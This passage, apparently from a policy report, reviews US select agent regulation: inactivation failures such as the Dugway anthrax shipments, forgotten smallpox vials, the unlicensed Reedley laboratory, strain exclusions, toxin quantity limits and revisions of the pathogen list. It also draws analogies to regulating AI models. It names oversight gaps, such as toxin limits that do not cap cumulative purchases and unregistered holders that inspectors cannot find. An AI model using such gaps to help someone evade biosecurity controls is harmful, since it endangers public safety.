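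The Department of Defense stopped its shipments, and in January 2017 new federal rules required laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents. In 2024, CDC proposed more detailed requirements. Laboratories would have to support each method with data from their own tests and include a safety margin in chemical methods. The principal investigator or a qualified deputy would sign a certificate within seven days. It would accompany every transfer, even within one institution, and the laboratory would keep it for three years after the material was gone.

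Certificates would make a bad batch easier to trace, but they alone would not have prevented the Dugway shipments, because whoever signed them would have relied on the same flawed test. The requirement for validation data is more promising, but it takes more of laboratories' time. Two commenters asked CDC to relax the testing requirements for bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, including a rule that laboratories test 10% of the treated material, and CDC declined.

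A similar mistake happened with a toxin. In November 2016, according to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had mistakenly sent a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres several times since 2011. No severe illness or death resulted. In these cases the holder misjudged its own material. Officials can misjudge material too, as when they excluded a weakened plague strain that later killed a researcher.

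### Vials that nobody remembered

On July 1, 2014, staff preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland found old boxes in a cold-storage room. Six of the vials inside were labeled as variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and appeared to date from the 1950s. An international agreement allows only two laboratories to hold the virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia. Nobody had been infected, but CDC grew live virus from two of the vials before destroying all six.

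The vials were already there in 2002, when the government asked every holder to declare its select agents, and they remained there through more than a decade of registration and inspection. No one appears to have hidden them. A laboratory cannot declare something that none of its staff know about, and inspectors check registered rooms and inventories, so they would not usually look in a forgotten storeroom. After the discovery, NIH searched its other laboratories and found more undeclared material, including ricin and plague bacteria.

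Forgotten samples are fairly common. In its January 2024 proposal, CDC disclosed at least 100 reports since 2003, or about five a year, from holders who had "discovered" a select agent or toxin they were not registered to possess. Many of the samples came from studies by people who had since left, and nobody had taken responsibility for them. Some had obsolete names, so a colleague who checked the label against the current list might have found no match. Others were in laboratories that had stopped using them, in some cases decades before the rules existed.

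The true number is probably higher, since the total includes only what people chose to report. Someone who finds an old vial can report it and expose their employer to a penalty, or put it in a steriliser without telling anyone.

Laboratories have also lacked a suitable form for reporting discoveries of unregistered agents. The existing form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, is for agents that have escaped or gone missing. CDC has proposed defining a loss as the inability to account for an agent that the holder knows it has, whereas a discovery involves an agent that the holder did not know it had. This mismatch makes it harder to count discoveries and compare their causes.

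CDC therefore proposed a new form, Form 6, and a clear duty to report any unregistered possession immediately unless an exclusion or exemption applied. Registered laboratories would have to use the form too, including when they knowingly acquired an agent before amending their certificate. CDC asked whether requiring them to file both the form and the amendment would be too much. It also said the form would help officials assess violations. That is a reasonable aim for a regulator, but it gives someone who finds an old vial another reason not to report it.

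More than two and a half years later, Form 6 was still a proposal. The agencies published another notice on September 8, 2026, and took comments until November 9, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. They estimated that all the programme's paperwork would take 8,919 hours a year, an increase of 5,416. Only part of the increase comes from the new form, because the agencies were also correcting earlier underestimates.

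### The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose at a warehouse and investigated. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with vials of biological samples. Its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had moved the business there from nearby Fresno and changed its name from Universal Meditech to Prestige Biotech.

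Local officials struggled to get federal help. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that the FBI declined to investigate and that CDC staff hung up on city officials. The CDC visited only after the local congressman intervened. Its investigators relied on labels to identify at least 20 potentially infectious agents. Lawfare reports that these included HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The committee said that the CDC refused to test any samples, even though the city offered to pay. The CDC disputed the committee's account and told Newsweek that it had been engaged "within its regulatory authorities".

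It is unclear whether the laboratory broke the select agent rules. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are not on the select agent list, so a laboratory that held only those would have had nothing to register. CDC maintained there was "no evidence" of select agents at the site, according to a passage from the committee's report reproduced by Legal Insurrection (2023), a conservative blog. The committee objected that CDC had not tested samples labelled COVID, even though SARS-CoV is a select agent. This objection is weak because SARS-CoV is the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the ordinary COVID-19 virus is not on the list.

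The committee had a stronger case over a freezer labelled "Ebola", since Ebola virus is a Tier 1 agent. Accounts differ on who found the freezer. According to a 2026 House speech published by GovInfo, local officials found it in a search after CDC's visit, but according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026), CDC investigators found it. The label was a good reason to test the contents, though it does not prove what the freezer held. Han reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the committee thought the lack of testing made it impossible to assess the risk fully.

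Prosecutors later gave a less alarming explanation. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, 2026) reports that the FDA, CDC and FBI traced the pathogens to a failed attempt to manufacture COVID tests and found no risk to humans. This explanation of where the pathogens came from is plausible, since a company developing diagnostic tests might well keep disease samples. However, the prosecutors did not explain how the agencies had ruled out any risk from samples that, by the committee's account, the CDC had refused to test.

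In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of 12 offences involving fraud, misbranded medical devices and a false statement to the FDA. None of the charges concerned possession of pathogens. Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial, and the court scheduled sentencing for December 14. State officials were still due to remove the last materials from the warehouse in November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

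A dissatisfied customer saw the material months before the city did. In mid-2022 the customer sued the company and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its Fresno site. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California says the inspection revealed refrigerators containing pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, and an animal room open to the rest of the building. Zhu then moved the company to Reedley to escape the lawsuit.

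In January 2026, after investigators received a report of items resembling those from Reedley, officers searched a Las Vegas house linked to the same people. Slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management describe an attempt to open a laboratory in the city. Items had come from California to an unlicensed site and a residence, and some were moved to the searched house in late 2023. The evidence fits storage at least as well as it fits Lawfare's account of a laboratory that kept running while Zhu was in custody. The FBI's tests found mostly components for diagnostic kits, the local station KTNV reported, along with some older influenza samples that had not been engineered. The FBI saw no continuing threat to public health.

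Federal law has been slow to respond. After the verdict in May 2026, Congressman David Valadao was still urging Congress to advance a bill on illegal laboratories, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The Reedley operator may never have been required to register under the select agent rules. If so, the problem was what the list covered, and stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have fixed it.

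### Who found the failures, and what inspectors could find

| Case | Kind of failure | Who noticed | How long it went unnoticed or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M infections | Not reported | A watchdog group requesting records | About 14 months for *Brucella* |
| CDC anthrax | Wrongly classified | Laboratory staff looking at old plates | About a week |
| Dugway anthrax | Wrongly classified | A company that received a sample | 12 years |
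| Ricin shipments | Wrongly classified | The department that received the toxin | About five years |
| Smallpox vials | Lost from inventory | Staff preparing for a move | Decades |
| Reedley laboratory | Never registered | A customer suing in Fresno, then a city officer | Unclear |

The programme's inspectors did not uncover any of these failures, but the table doesn't show how good inspectors are, because these cases are well known only because they surfaced in dramatic ways. When an inspector finds a faulty procedure early, the laboratory corrects it and the public rarely hears about it, so well-known cases are likely to overrepresent the failures that inspections miss.

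Unreported infections are the problem that better inspection could most easily catch. Texas A&M's files contained the evidence, and a group with no regulatory powers obtained it on request. An inspector could compare records of illness, blood tests and equipment faults with the incidents a laboratory had reported. Such checks would work less well where staff saw their own doctors and never mentioned their work.

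Inspectors could also catch some wrongly classified material, if they had the expertise to question a laboratory's methods. At Dugway, an inspector who asked what share of each batch the technicians tested, and how many survivors that test could miss, might have found the problem without testing any samples. Sending a few supposedly dead samples to an independent laboratory would have been a more direct check. More than half of the remaining batches contained live spores, so even a few careful retests would probably have exposed the failure. Improvised work like the CDC experiment is harder to catch, because it may be over before an inspector arrives.

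Inspectors can find missing vials by looking for each item listed in the inventory, but to find forgotten samples that were never listed, they have to pick vials from the freezer and look for their entries. Financial auditors check in both directions. Inspectors would still miss samples in rooms they don't enter. Laboratories could do more themselves by clearing out freezers whenever a researcher leaves or a building closes, particularly if they could report what they found without much fear of a penalty.

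Inspections are least effective against holders who never register, because inspectors have no address to visit. Finding these holders requires leads from suppliers, couriers, customers or local officials, and an agency willing to follow up on those leads. In Reedley, the city supplied the lead, but according to the committee, the city then had to go through its congressman to get CDC to visit the warehouse.

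The cases are also not a reliable basis for ranking the four kinds by frequency. An infected person may see a doctor, and a forgotten vial may turn up when a laboratory moves. But a live sample labelled as dead can go unnoticed until somebody tries to grow it, and many users have no reason to try. Wrongly classified material could therefore be more common than the few known cases suggest.

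## Weakened strains and other materials left outside the rules

The military laboratory that shipped live anthrax for 12 years wrongly believed that its spores were dead and therefore outside the rules. Officials also deliberately exclude a good deal of material. Much of it is harmless, but the exclusions also cover some weakened live strains and small amounts of toxin that officials have decided do not pose a severe threat. In 2009 one of the weakened strains killed a researcher in Chicago.

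### Routes out of regulation

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document* (2019) describes more than a dozen ways in which material can fall outside the rules. The main ones cover:

- a weakened strain that officials have excluded by name
- a toxin, if the researcher in charge has no more than a set quantity
- inactivated material, in which a laboratory has killed the organisms by a method it has tested and has then checked for survivors
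- an agent in its natural setting, such as an infected wild animal, if nobody has deliberately introduced, cultivated, collected or extracted it

Without the exclusion for natural settings, the rules would cover many farms and gardens. *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents* (Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues) explains, for example, that the rules do not apply to ricin still in the castor bean. The boundary is less obvious when scientists study an animal that caught a disease naturally. CDC already had a policy on such studies, and in January 2024 it proposed adding that policy to the rules to clarify the requirements.

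Officials decide which strains to exclude. For the other three routes, holders generally decide whether their material qualifies, and nobody reviews the decision beforehand. A laboratory can ask for a ruling in unusual cases, such as when the required test would use up its small sample of filtered serum. Officials have also excluded some whole subtypes, including the milder kinds of bird flu virus, but only for holders who can identify what they have.

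### How officials exclude a strain

Anyone may apply, with or without a certificate. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the applicant should provide evidence that the strain has no history of causing disease, that known genetic changes make it weak, and that those changes rarely reverse. Officials also want measurements from animal tests, an assessment of how hard it would be to engineer the strain back to full strength, and any published papers that support the request.

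For agents that threaten people, a committee of federal scientists reviews the evidence. Its members come from CDC, the NIH, the FDA, the agriculture and defence departments and other agencies. They can recommend approval, refusal, or a delay until the applicant supplies more data. The director of CDC's half of the programme then decides, and APHIS must agree if the agent also threatens animals. An applicant whose request is refused can ask for reconsideration.

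An exclusion takes effect as soon as the Federal Select Agent Program notifies the applicant. The programme also posts it online so that other laboratories can use the strain without submitting their own applications. Most entries on its *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* list have a date, a short explanation and references to the research. Outsiders can't check every entry, because a couple of the explanations rely partly on unpublished data and the programme does not name certain excluded bird flu vaccine strains for proprietary reasons.

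Smith and colleagues reviewed CDC's records and found that from 2003 to 2017 it received 79 requests to exclude materials from its rules and approved 60 of them (76%). Thirteen of the approvals came in 2017 and were for strains of two related bacteria with the same genetic change. Counting those as a single request would lower the approval rate to about 72%. Most refusals were for lack of data on how weak or non-toxic the material was. Applicants have little reason to request an exclusion they cannot justify, so the high approval rate does not mean that officials are lenient.

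If someone restores or enhances an excluded strain's virulence, the strain is again subject to all the usual rules, including the requirement for prior approval of restricted experiments. But the researcher who alters a strain is usually the first person able to notice that it has become more dangerous, and the exclusion depends on that person recognising and reporting the change. Even an unaltered strain may remain subject to other controls, such as the NIH's guidelines on genetic research. APHIS may also require a permit to import or transport it, and the applicant or shipper must verify that the strain is on the exclusion list or has a letter of exclusion.

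### Anthrax and swine fever

Several of the earliest exclusions were for vaccine strains. Shipping rules before 2003 had exempted weakened strains approved for human vaccination, and officials reviewed these under the new rules and excluded them. In February 2003 they also excluded the Sterne strain of anthrax, which has been used to vaccinate both people and animals. Studies had found strains of its type to be 100,000 to ten million times less virulent than comparable full-strength strains.

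The Pasteur strain of anthrax is also weakened, but laboratories still need a certificate for it. APHIS once proposed taking it off the list, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*. When CDC asked for comments in 2020, only one favoured removal, and in 2024 CDC proposed keeping the strain on the list.

Being weak is evidently not enough to get a strain excluded. The Pasteur strain of anthrax is still on the list, though it has its own entry outside Tier 1 and so is treated somewhat more lightly than other anthrax. It was among the agents most often registered in 2024, so keeping it on the list affects many laboratories, though some of them would need a certificate for other agents anyway.

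Officials can also change their minds, as they did with African swine fever, a disease of pigs. In Pork Business' *ARS Advances Fight Against Deadly African Swine Fever Virus*, Douglas Gladue, a scientist at the agriculture department's research service, welcomed the exclusion of three vaccine candidates because it could allow other laboratories to work on them. His laboratory was one of only two in the country allowed to handle the virus. The research service is also one of three bodies whose experts review exclusion requests for livestock diseases, so its scientists may have colleagues among the reviewers.

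APHIS excluded at least five weakened swine fever strains in 2020 and 2021, and by February 2024 it had withdrawn three of the exclusions. It withdrew two in January 2022, after research suggested that the strains were genetically unstable and might become virulent again. APHIS's *Notice of Withdrawal of Select Agent Regulatory Exclusions* (2022) describes this information as "either unavailable or not provided" when the reviewers met. APHIS's sources included two journal articles from a Chinese veterinary institute, one of them published in 2020, before the second of the reviewers' two meetings on these strains. A more thorough search might have found that article in time.

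According to APHIS's *Notice of Withdrawal of Select Agent Regulatory Exclusion* (2024), the remaining withdrawal came after studies for a European Union project showed that the strain could regain virulence under certain conditions. Laboratories had been free to hold the strain without a select agent certificate for nearly four years when APHIS ended the exclusion on February 7, 2024. APHIS also refused a request that year to exclude the same strain.

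Withdrawing an exclusion is harder than granting one. APHIS notified every entity it knew had the strains, but it may have missed some, because holders of excluded strains do not have to identify themselves to the programme. It also waited three months to publish the 2024 withdrawal and planned to keep the strain on the online exclusion list until then, so a laboratory that checked the list in the meantime would apparently have found the strain still on it.

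### The death of Malcolm Casadaban

*U of Chicago plague researcher dies of probably lab acquired infection* (Thomas, 2009) reported the death of Malcolm Casadaban, a professor of molecular genetics at the University of Chicago. He worked with a weakened strain of plague bacteria, of a type that officials had excluded from the rules in March 2003. According to the university's *Rare infection may have caused death of Chicago scientist*, the strain was not known to make healthy adults ill and did not require the special precautions for virulent plague.

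CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* gives the fullest account, though it does not name Casadaban. He last worked in the laboratory on September 4, 2009. Six days later he went to a clinic with a fever, aches and a cough. A doctor suspected flu or a similar infection and referred him to an emergency department, but he did not go. On September 13 an ambulance took him to a hospital, where he died about 13 hours later.

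Neither the clinic nor the hospital had recorded his occupation. Three days after his death, an emergency doctor learned he had worked in a laboratory that studied dangerous pathogens. Two days after that, genetic sequencing pointed to plague or a close relative. Health officials offered antibiotics to 30 colleagues and 65 other contacts and found no further infections.

Tests after his death showed that Casadaban had hereditary haemochromatosis, a condition that makes the body absorb too much iron. His blood iron was more than three times the upper limit of the normal range, and investigators found no evidence that he had known about the condition. The strain was weak because it was poor at acquiring iron. CDC suggested that the excess iron in his body had compensated for this defect and allowed the bacteria to cause severe disease.

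CDC also tested the bacteria from his blood in ordinary mice. Fewer than 3% of the mice died, even at the highest dose, and the laboratory's original stock gave a similar result. The bacteria had acquired a gene for antibiotic resistance, a common laboratory marker, which suggests that someone had altered them during routine research. CDC found no sign that they had gained a new way to cause disease. The strain could therefore have passed the kind of animal test that exclusions depend on, even though it had killed a man.

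A later experiment gives limited support to the iron explanation CDC proposed. In *Protection and Safety Evaluation of Live Constructions*, researchers gave a weakened plague strain to ten mice with an inherited form of iron overload, and two died. None of the ordinary mice in the same test died.

Iron may not be the whole explanation. Casadaban had diabetes, which can make bacterial infections more severe, and his blood also contained a streptococcus. *A Perilous Combination* (Erly, Fleck-Derderian and colleagues, 2023) describes nine people infected with both plague and streptococci, including Casadaban. Eight of them died, and none of those eight had received timely and effective treatment for plague. Investigators never established how Casadaban became infected, but colleagues said he did not always wear gloves when handling the bacteria, and he had missed some required safety training.

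The Federal Select Agent Program states that no laboratory workers have died since 2003, but it limits that statement to "work with select agents and toxins in regulated laboratories". Casadaban's death does not contradict it, because the strain that killed him was not legally a select agent. A different group on another floor of the same building worked with a virulent plague strain that was. If that strain had killed someone in that group, the programme could not have made the same statement.

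The statement is therefore evidence about the safety of work with regulated strains, but weak evidence about work with plague bacteria in general. The programme's record could also improve just because researchers switched from regulated strains to excluded ones, since deaths from excluded strains would not count. Switching probably does make the work safer, but we can't tell by how much from the official figures.

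Officials kept the exclusion, and in 2023 Erly and colleagues still described this type of strain as excluded. Keeping it is defensible because the legal test is whether a strain poses a severe threat to public health and safety, and one death in a man with several risk factors does not establish that. CDC advised laboratories to follow standard safety practices even with weakened strains and to watch for unexplained illness among their staff. It also urged doctors to ask patients about their work.

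### How toxin limits work

Unlike bacteria, toxins cannot multiply, so the amount a person holds caps the harm they could do with it. To help set the limits, the Department of Homeland Security modelled attacks in which people inhaled or swallowed different quantities of each toxin. CDC says the limits reflect how potent each toxin is and how much someone could hold without posing a threat to public safety.

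CDC applied this reasoning to conotoxins, poisons from marine cone snails. In January 2024 it proposed raising the limit for the regulated kind from 100 mg to 200 mg, because the rules allowed much larger amounts of toxins with comparable lethal doses. During an earlier revision, a commenter had argued that conotoxins should stay on the list because they were about as poisonous as saxitoxin and tetrodotoxin, and CDC agreed. The two conclusions are compatible, and the proposed 200 mg is still well below the 500 mg limit for those two toxins.

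The limit is now 200 mg. CDC said it had inadvertently left the increase out of its previous revision, which became final in 2017, and correcting the oversight took more than seven years. The calculation behind the limit is also less precise than it might look. CDC received no comments on whether to raise or lower any of the toxin limits, and thought this was probably because there is too little evidence on lethal doses in people.

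Other limits have risen further. The table compares current limits with those on a list from UCCS, a university in Colorado, that appears to date from November 2008.

| Toxin | Limit in about 2008 | Limit now |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 100 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Ricin | 100 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Saxitoxin | 100 mg | 500 mg |
| Tetrodotoxin | 100 mg | 500 mg |
| Conotoxins | 100 mg | 200 mg |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins | 5 mg | 100 mg |
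| Diacetoxyscirpenol | 1,000 mg | 10,000 mg |
| T-2 toxin | 1,000 mg | 10,000 mg |

The higher limits reflect a different judgement about how much of each toxin is dangerous.

Each limit applies to what a researcher has at any one time and does not restrict how much they buy over a year. This suits ordinary research, in which people use up a supply and order more. But it relies on buyers using up what they have, and the limit provides no way to check this. The main safeguard is the seller, who must check and record who the buyer is and why they need the toxin. CDC may inspect these records without warning, but sellers only have to send them in if CDC asks, so the safeguard depends partly on how often it asks.

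### Why diagnostic laboratories are exempt

Diagnostic laboratories need different treatment because they cannot know in advance which organisms their samples will contain. If they needed a certificate to test any sample that might contain a select agent, the government would have to license nearly every hospital laboratory or accept that many would stop testing. The exemption avoids this by imposing duties only after a laboratory identifies an agent. A laboratory that wants to keep the agent, instead of destroying or transferring it, must apply for registration.

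In 2024, unregistered laboratories filed 23% of the identification reports to CDC and 44% of those to APHIS. Officials can also relax reporting requirements when they would produce too many reports. During that year's bird flu outbreak, officials waived some of these requirements for the virus.

The exemption does little to protect staff before they know what they are handling, which is probably when most exposures in these laboratories happen. But the material stays regulated, so the laboratories have to report those exposures. An exclusion removes both the safety requirements and the duty to report. Anyone designing a registry has to choose between exemption and exclusion, including for derivative AI models.

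### Whether exclusions are worth the risk

The main argument for exclusions is that they give researchers a reason to choose safer material. If a weakened strain required the same locks, background checks and inspections as the virulent one, a laboratory that had already paid for these would save little by using the weakened strain. The CDC laboratory whose staff may have been exposed to live anthrax in 2014 could have run the same experiment with a harmless strain. Smith and colleagues also point out that exclusions allow a wider range of scientists to do research. Universities made 80% of the requests in their review, though they were about a third of registered entities.

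Exclusions particularly help vaccine developers, since many vaccines are weakened strains. In 2012, officials excluded a candidate Rift Valley fever vaccine that mosquitoes cannot transmit. Excluded strains are also useful for checking diagnostic tests and for teaching, since students can practise with them without FBI approval.

The Chicago case illustrates the main objection, that a strain safe for most people may still kill someone with an unusual vulnerability. The law tells officials to consider children and other vulnerable groups when they decide which agents to list, but the published criteria for excluding a strain do not mention them. Some applicants have gone further than the criteria require. For one strain excluded in 2015, researchers tested mice with severely weakened immune systems as well as ordinary mice, and all of them survived.

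More tests of this kind would help, but no set of animal tests can cover every human condition. Casadaban did not know he had haemochromatosis. In HealthDay's *Hemochromatosis Linked to Death From Yersinia Exposure*, University of Chicago doctors warn that other researchers with the undiagnosed condition may be at risk. It may be more practical to tell staff which conditions could make a particular strain dangerous to them, and to offer a test where one exists.

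Officials who exclude a strain also assume that it will stay as it was when they reviewed it. The swine fever withdrawals show that this assumption can be wrong, and the resistance gene in the Chicago bacteria shows how casually laboratories may alter a strain. That change did not make the bacteria more virulent, but CDC investigated it only because someone had died.

No one knows how often excluded strains cause harm. CDC described Casadaban's death as the first reported from a weakened plague strain, which suggests that such deaths are rare but is not evidence about milder illness or other species. The programme does not know how many people work with excluded strains, so it could not calculate a rate even if it knew of every infection. Its release figures appear to cover only listed agents. When CDC asked in 2020 whether *Brucella* should stay on the list, one commenter warned that hospitals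 would probably stop reporting exposures if it were removed.

Some infections may also go undiagnosed. Doctors worked out what had killed Casadaban only after his death, and if a colleague had caught a milder case, they might have recovered from what looked like flu without being tested for plague. Requiring laboratories to file a short notice of possession and report infections would fill much of this gap without background checks or inspections. This would add some paperwork for laboratories that had chosen the safer strain, but with those notices APHIS would have known whom to contact when it withdrew the swine fever exclusions.

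## How the list of regulated pathogens has been revised

An exclusion exempts a single weakened strain from regulation. To deregulate a whole species or regulate a new one, officials have to publish a rule that changes the list. The rules they have published since 2010 give some idea of how well a legal list keeps up with science, which an AI threshold would also have to do.

### A two-year duty

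The 2002 law requires the health and agriculture departments to review and republish their lists at least every two years. CDC breaks the health criteria down into 15 factors, including how long an agent survives in the air, how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, and how hard it would be to clean up. Federal law also requires the health department to consult scientific experts, including some in children's health. The law sets no weights or passing score, so two competent panels could produce different lists.

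In 2018, Congress gave the agriculture department an extra criterion. According to APHIS's proposed rule *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), officials must consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research into the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. The health department does not have to consider this, though it may consider anything it thinks appropriate.

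Revisions have come more than two years apart. The health department requested comments on one in July 2010, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (2010), and issued the resulting rules in October 2012. An APHIS notice (2015) opened the next revision in February 2015. In January 2016, officials proposed removing some agents, but the rule issued a year later removed none. CDC began another revision in March 2020.

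APHIS's final rule of December 2024 states that the department began its latest review within two years of completing the previous one. If starting within two years is enough to comply with the law, a review can last indefinitely.

### From the 2020 notice to the 2025 list

On March 17, 2020, both departments asked the public which agents to keep, add or remove. CDC received 335 comments and APHIS received 224. A committee of federal scientists met seven times between June and December to consider the comments sent to CDC. The departments published nothing more on the revision until January 30, 2024, when they proposed specific changes. They took comments for 60 days. On December 17, they issued final rules, which took effect on January 16, 2025.

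The whole process took 58 months, 37 of them between the committee's last meeting and the proposal, so neither public comment nor scientific review was the main cause of delay. The pandemic presumably accounts for some of the delay. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance would fall roughly a hundredfold in 58 months, according to estimates that McKernon and colleagues cite.

The 2024 proposals combined changes to the list with many changes to how the programme runs. Commenters mostly supported the list changes but raised legal and practical concerns about the others. The departments therefore split the package in two, which CDC said would avoid unnecessary delay to the list changes.

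| Proposal in January 2024 | Outcome in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Remove three *Brucella* species | Adopted |
| Remove African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize and sugar cane | Adopted |
| Move Nipah virus into Tier 1 | Adopted |
| Move the bacteria that make botulinum toxin out of Tier 1 | Dropped |
| Change "monkeypox virus" to "Mpox virus (clade I)" | Dropped |
| Rename Ebola virus as the genus *Ebolavirus* | Adopted |
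| Raise the conotoxin limit to 200 mg | Adopted |
| Define releases and discoveries, and add rules on killing agents, treating wastewater and checking laboratories | Left for a second rule |

The duty to report discovered agents was still pending in September 2026, so *Brucella* might still be on the list if the departments had not split the package.

### What listing *Brucella* cost

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, the disease that a Texas A&M researcher caught in 2006. People usually catch it from infected animals or animal products. According to CDC, it typically feels like flu, responds to antibiotics and kills 1 to 2% of identified patients who go untreated. The bacteria were probably put on the list partly because *Brucella suis* was one of the first biological weapons the United States developed, in the 1950s. It also takes few bacteria to infect a person.

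In 2020, 325 of the 335 comments to CDC supported removing at least one of the three species. Of these, 286 concerned only *B. abortus*, which infects cattle and bison, and asked for less regulation so that researchers could develop better vaccines and tests for livestock. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, and these commenters seem to have had a stake in cattle, but they would also know better than most what burdens the rules imposed.

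The restrictions most clearly hindered vaccine trials. A realistic trial puts vaccinated animals in with naturally infected ones to see whether they catch the disease. The regulations exclude naturally infected animals, but only until a researcher deliberately exposes healthy animals to them. A trial on open pasture would therefore have had to meet the requirements for a registered laboratory, and APHIS acknowledged that the restrictions had effectively prohibited such trials.

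Few couriers would carry the bacteria, so shipping became too expensive for many laboratories, and they shared fewer samples. Commenters told CDC that fewer scientists were entering the field. Livestock groups complained that existing tests sometimes gave false positives, which threatened farm businesses. They said delisting would speed up work on better tests.

APHIS cited as a precedent the fungus that causes valley fever, which both departments removed from their lists in October 2012. Since then, researchers have studied the fungus more, and doctors have become more familiar with the disease. However, valley fever has been spreading in California, which could have drawn researchers' attention even if the fungus had stayed on the lists.

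### The case for keeping *Brucella*

In its proposal, CDC counted four comments in favour of keeping *Brucella* on the list, but in its final rule it counted two. One commenter feared that if the bacteria were removed, state laboratories would stop accepting suspect samples and hospital laboratories would have to confirm the diagnosis without suitable safety equipment. CDC replied that it doesn't decide what state laboratories test, and that hospital staff would encounter the bacteria in unidentified samples whether or not they were listed.

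The commenter who warned that hospitals would stop reporting exposures also pointed out that *Brucella* was the work-acquired infection that clinical laboratories reported most often. CDC answered that brucellosis is rarely fatal, seldom passes between people and is easy to treat. Those are good reasons to think the bacteria do not pose a severe threat, but they do not address the loss of information. Public health authorities still collect reports of brucellosis cases, but laboratories no longer have to tell the select agent programme about exposures that cause no illness, or about infections like the one Texas A&M concealed.

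The programme will therefore probably count fewer releases from 2025 onwards, even if laboratories are no safer. Anyone comparing these figures with those from earlier years would need to exclude *Brucella* from the earlier ones.

Some oversight remains. CDC still recommends the same high-containment precautions, and anyone moving the bacteria needs an APHIS permit, which costs $150. By comparison, CDC has estimated that registering a medium-sized research laboratory for a select agent costs about $79,000 in the first year.

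### Hantaviruses and Tier 1

CDC also asked in 2020 whether to add four hantaviruses, which people mostly catch from rodents. It considered them because they are often fatal and seemed to infect at low doses. One commenter agreed and three objected. Two of the objectors argued that CDC's estimates of the infectious dose were too low, citing experiments on primates and the rarity of human infections in places where infected rodents are common. They also said that the viruses are very hard to grow and almost never pass between people.

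CDC accepted these points and did not propose listing the viruses. Commenters corrected the agency's evidence before it could burden laboratories, which is what the comment process is for. One of the reasons may not last, though, since a virus that is hard to grow today may become easier as methods improve.

Officials have also changed how strictly they regulate agents already on the list. In the 2012 revision, they created Tier 1 for the agents whose misuse could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage, as Executive Order 13546 had required in 2010. Before creating it, they asked whether Tier 1 security should vary with what a laboratory does with an agent, according to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012).

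The 2024 rule moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 against the advice of nine of the ten people who commented. CDC cited the virus's fatality rate of 40 to 100% and its ability to spread between people. The change also added little burden, because every laboratory registered for Nipah already held another Tier 1 agent. APHIS, which regulates the virus jointly with CDC, forgot to propose the same change and had to add it to its final rule.

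The bacteria that make botulinum toxin stayed in Tier 1 for a different reason. CDC agreed that they do not meet the standard, because the toxin causes the mass harm and the bacteria themselves do not normally cause disease. Nine of 14 commenters supported moving them down, but three objected that one experiment can involve both the bacteria and the toxin, so staff would have to work out which rules applied at each step. CDC decided this would cause too much confusion. The decision is sensible administratively, but it leaves laboratories under Tier 1 rules for an agent that officials don't think belongs there.

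### When a pathogen changes its name

The list also needs revising when scientists rename pathogens. CDC proposed replacing "monkeypox virus" with "Mpox virus (clade I)", which refers only to the more dangerous of the virus's two main branches. CDC presented this as an update to terminology, but it would have changed what the law covered. Many diagnostic tests detect the virus without identifying the branch. A laboratory with such a result must treat the sample as a select agent under the existing name, but would not have known whether the sample was one under the new name. CDC kept the old name and continued to exclude the milder branch.

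The exclusion for South American strains of eastern equine encephalitis virus caused a similar problem. Scientists now call these strains Madariaga virus. CDC proposed deleting the outdated exclusion without adding the new name. Two commenters asked whether Madariaga virus would still be excluded, and CDC confirmed in the final rule that it is.

Renaming Ebola virus as the genus *Ebolavirus* was simpler, since CDC already used the old name for all six known species in the genus. Any species that scientists add to the genus will be covered automatically. CDC also now posts current virus names on the programme's website, so it does not have to issue a rule every time a name changes.

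### The chimeric virus rule

Officials can act much faster when they treat a change as urgent. In November 2021, CDC listed hybrids made by inserting certain genes from SARS-CoV, the original SARS virus, into SARS-CoV-2, the COVID-19 virus. It feared that such a hybrid could spread like SARS-CoV-2 and cause disease as severe as SARS-CoV does.

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before they issue a rule. They can skip this step for "good cause", such as when it would be impracticable or against the public interest, if they publish their reasons. CDC justified skipping it by saying that nobody was overseeing these experiments, that it could not predict how dangerous the hybrids would be, and that an escape would require a costly emergency response. It did not point to any laboratory that was making or planning to make such a hybrid.

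The rule took effect on November 17, the day CDC published it. Holders had a month to declare the viruses and three months to register. CDC took comments afterwards, received three, and confirmed the rule unchanged in March 2023.

Because CDC issued the rule quickly, it took effect without a clear definition of "virulence factor", a term it depended on. Two of the three commenters asked CDC to explain the term more clearly. CDC agreed and included a definition in the final rule, more than 15 months after the duty began. The delay may have caused little trouble, because nobody had applied to work with the viruses by September 2022, according to the final rule published by GovInfo. Either the rule discouraged such experiments or nobody had wanted to do them.

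### Whether removal is harder than addition

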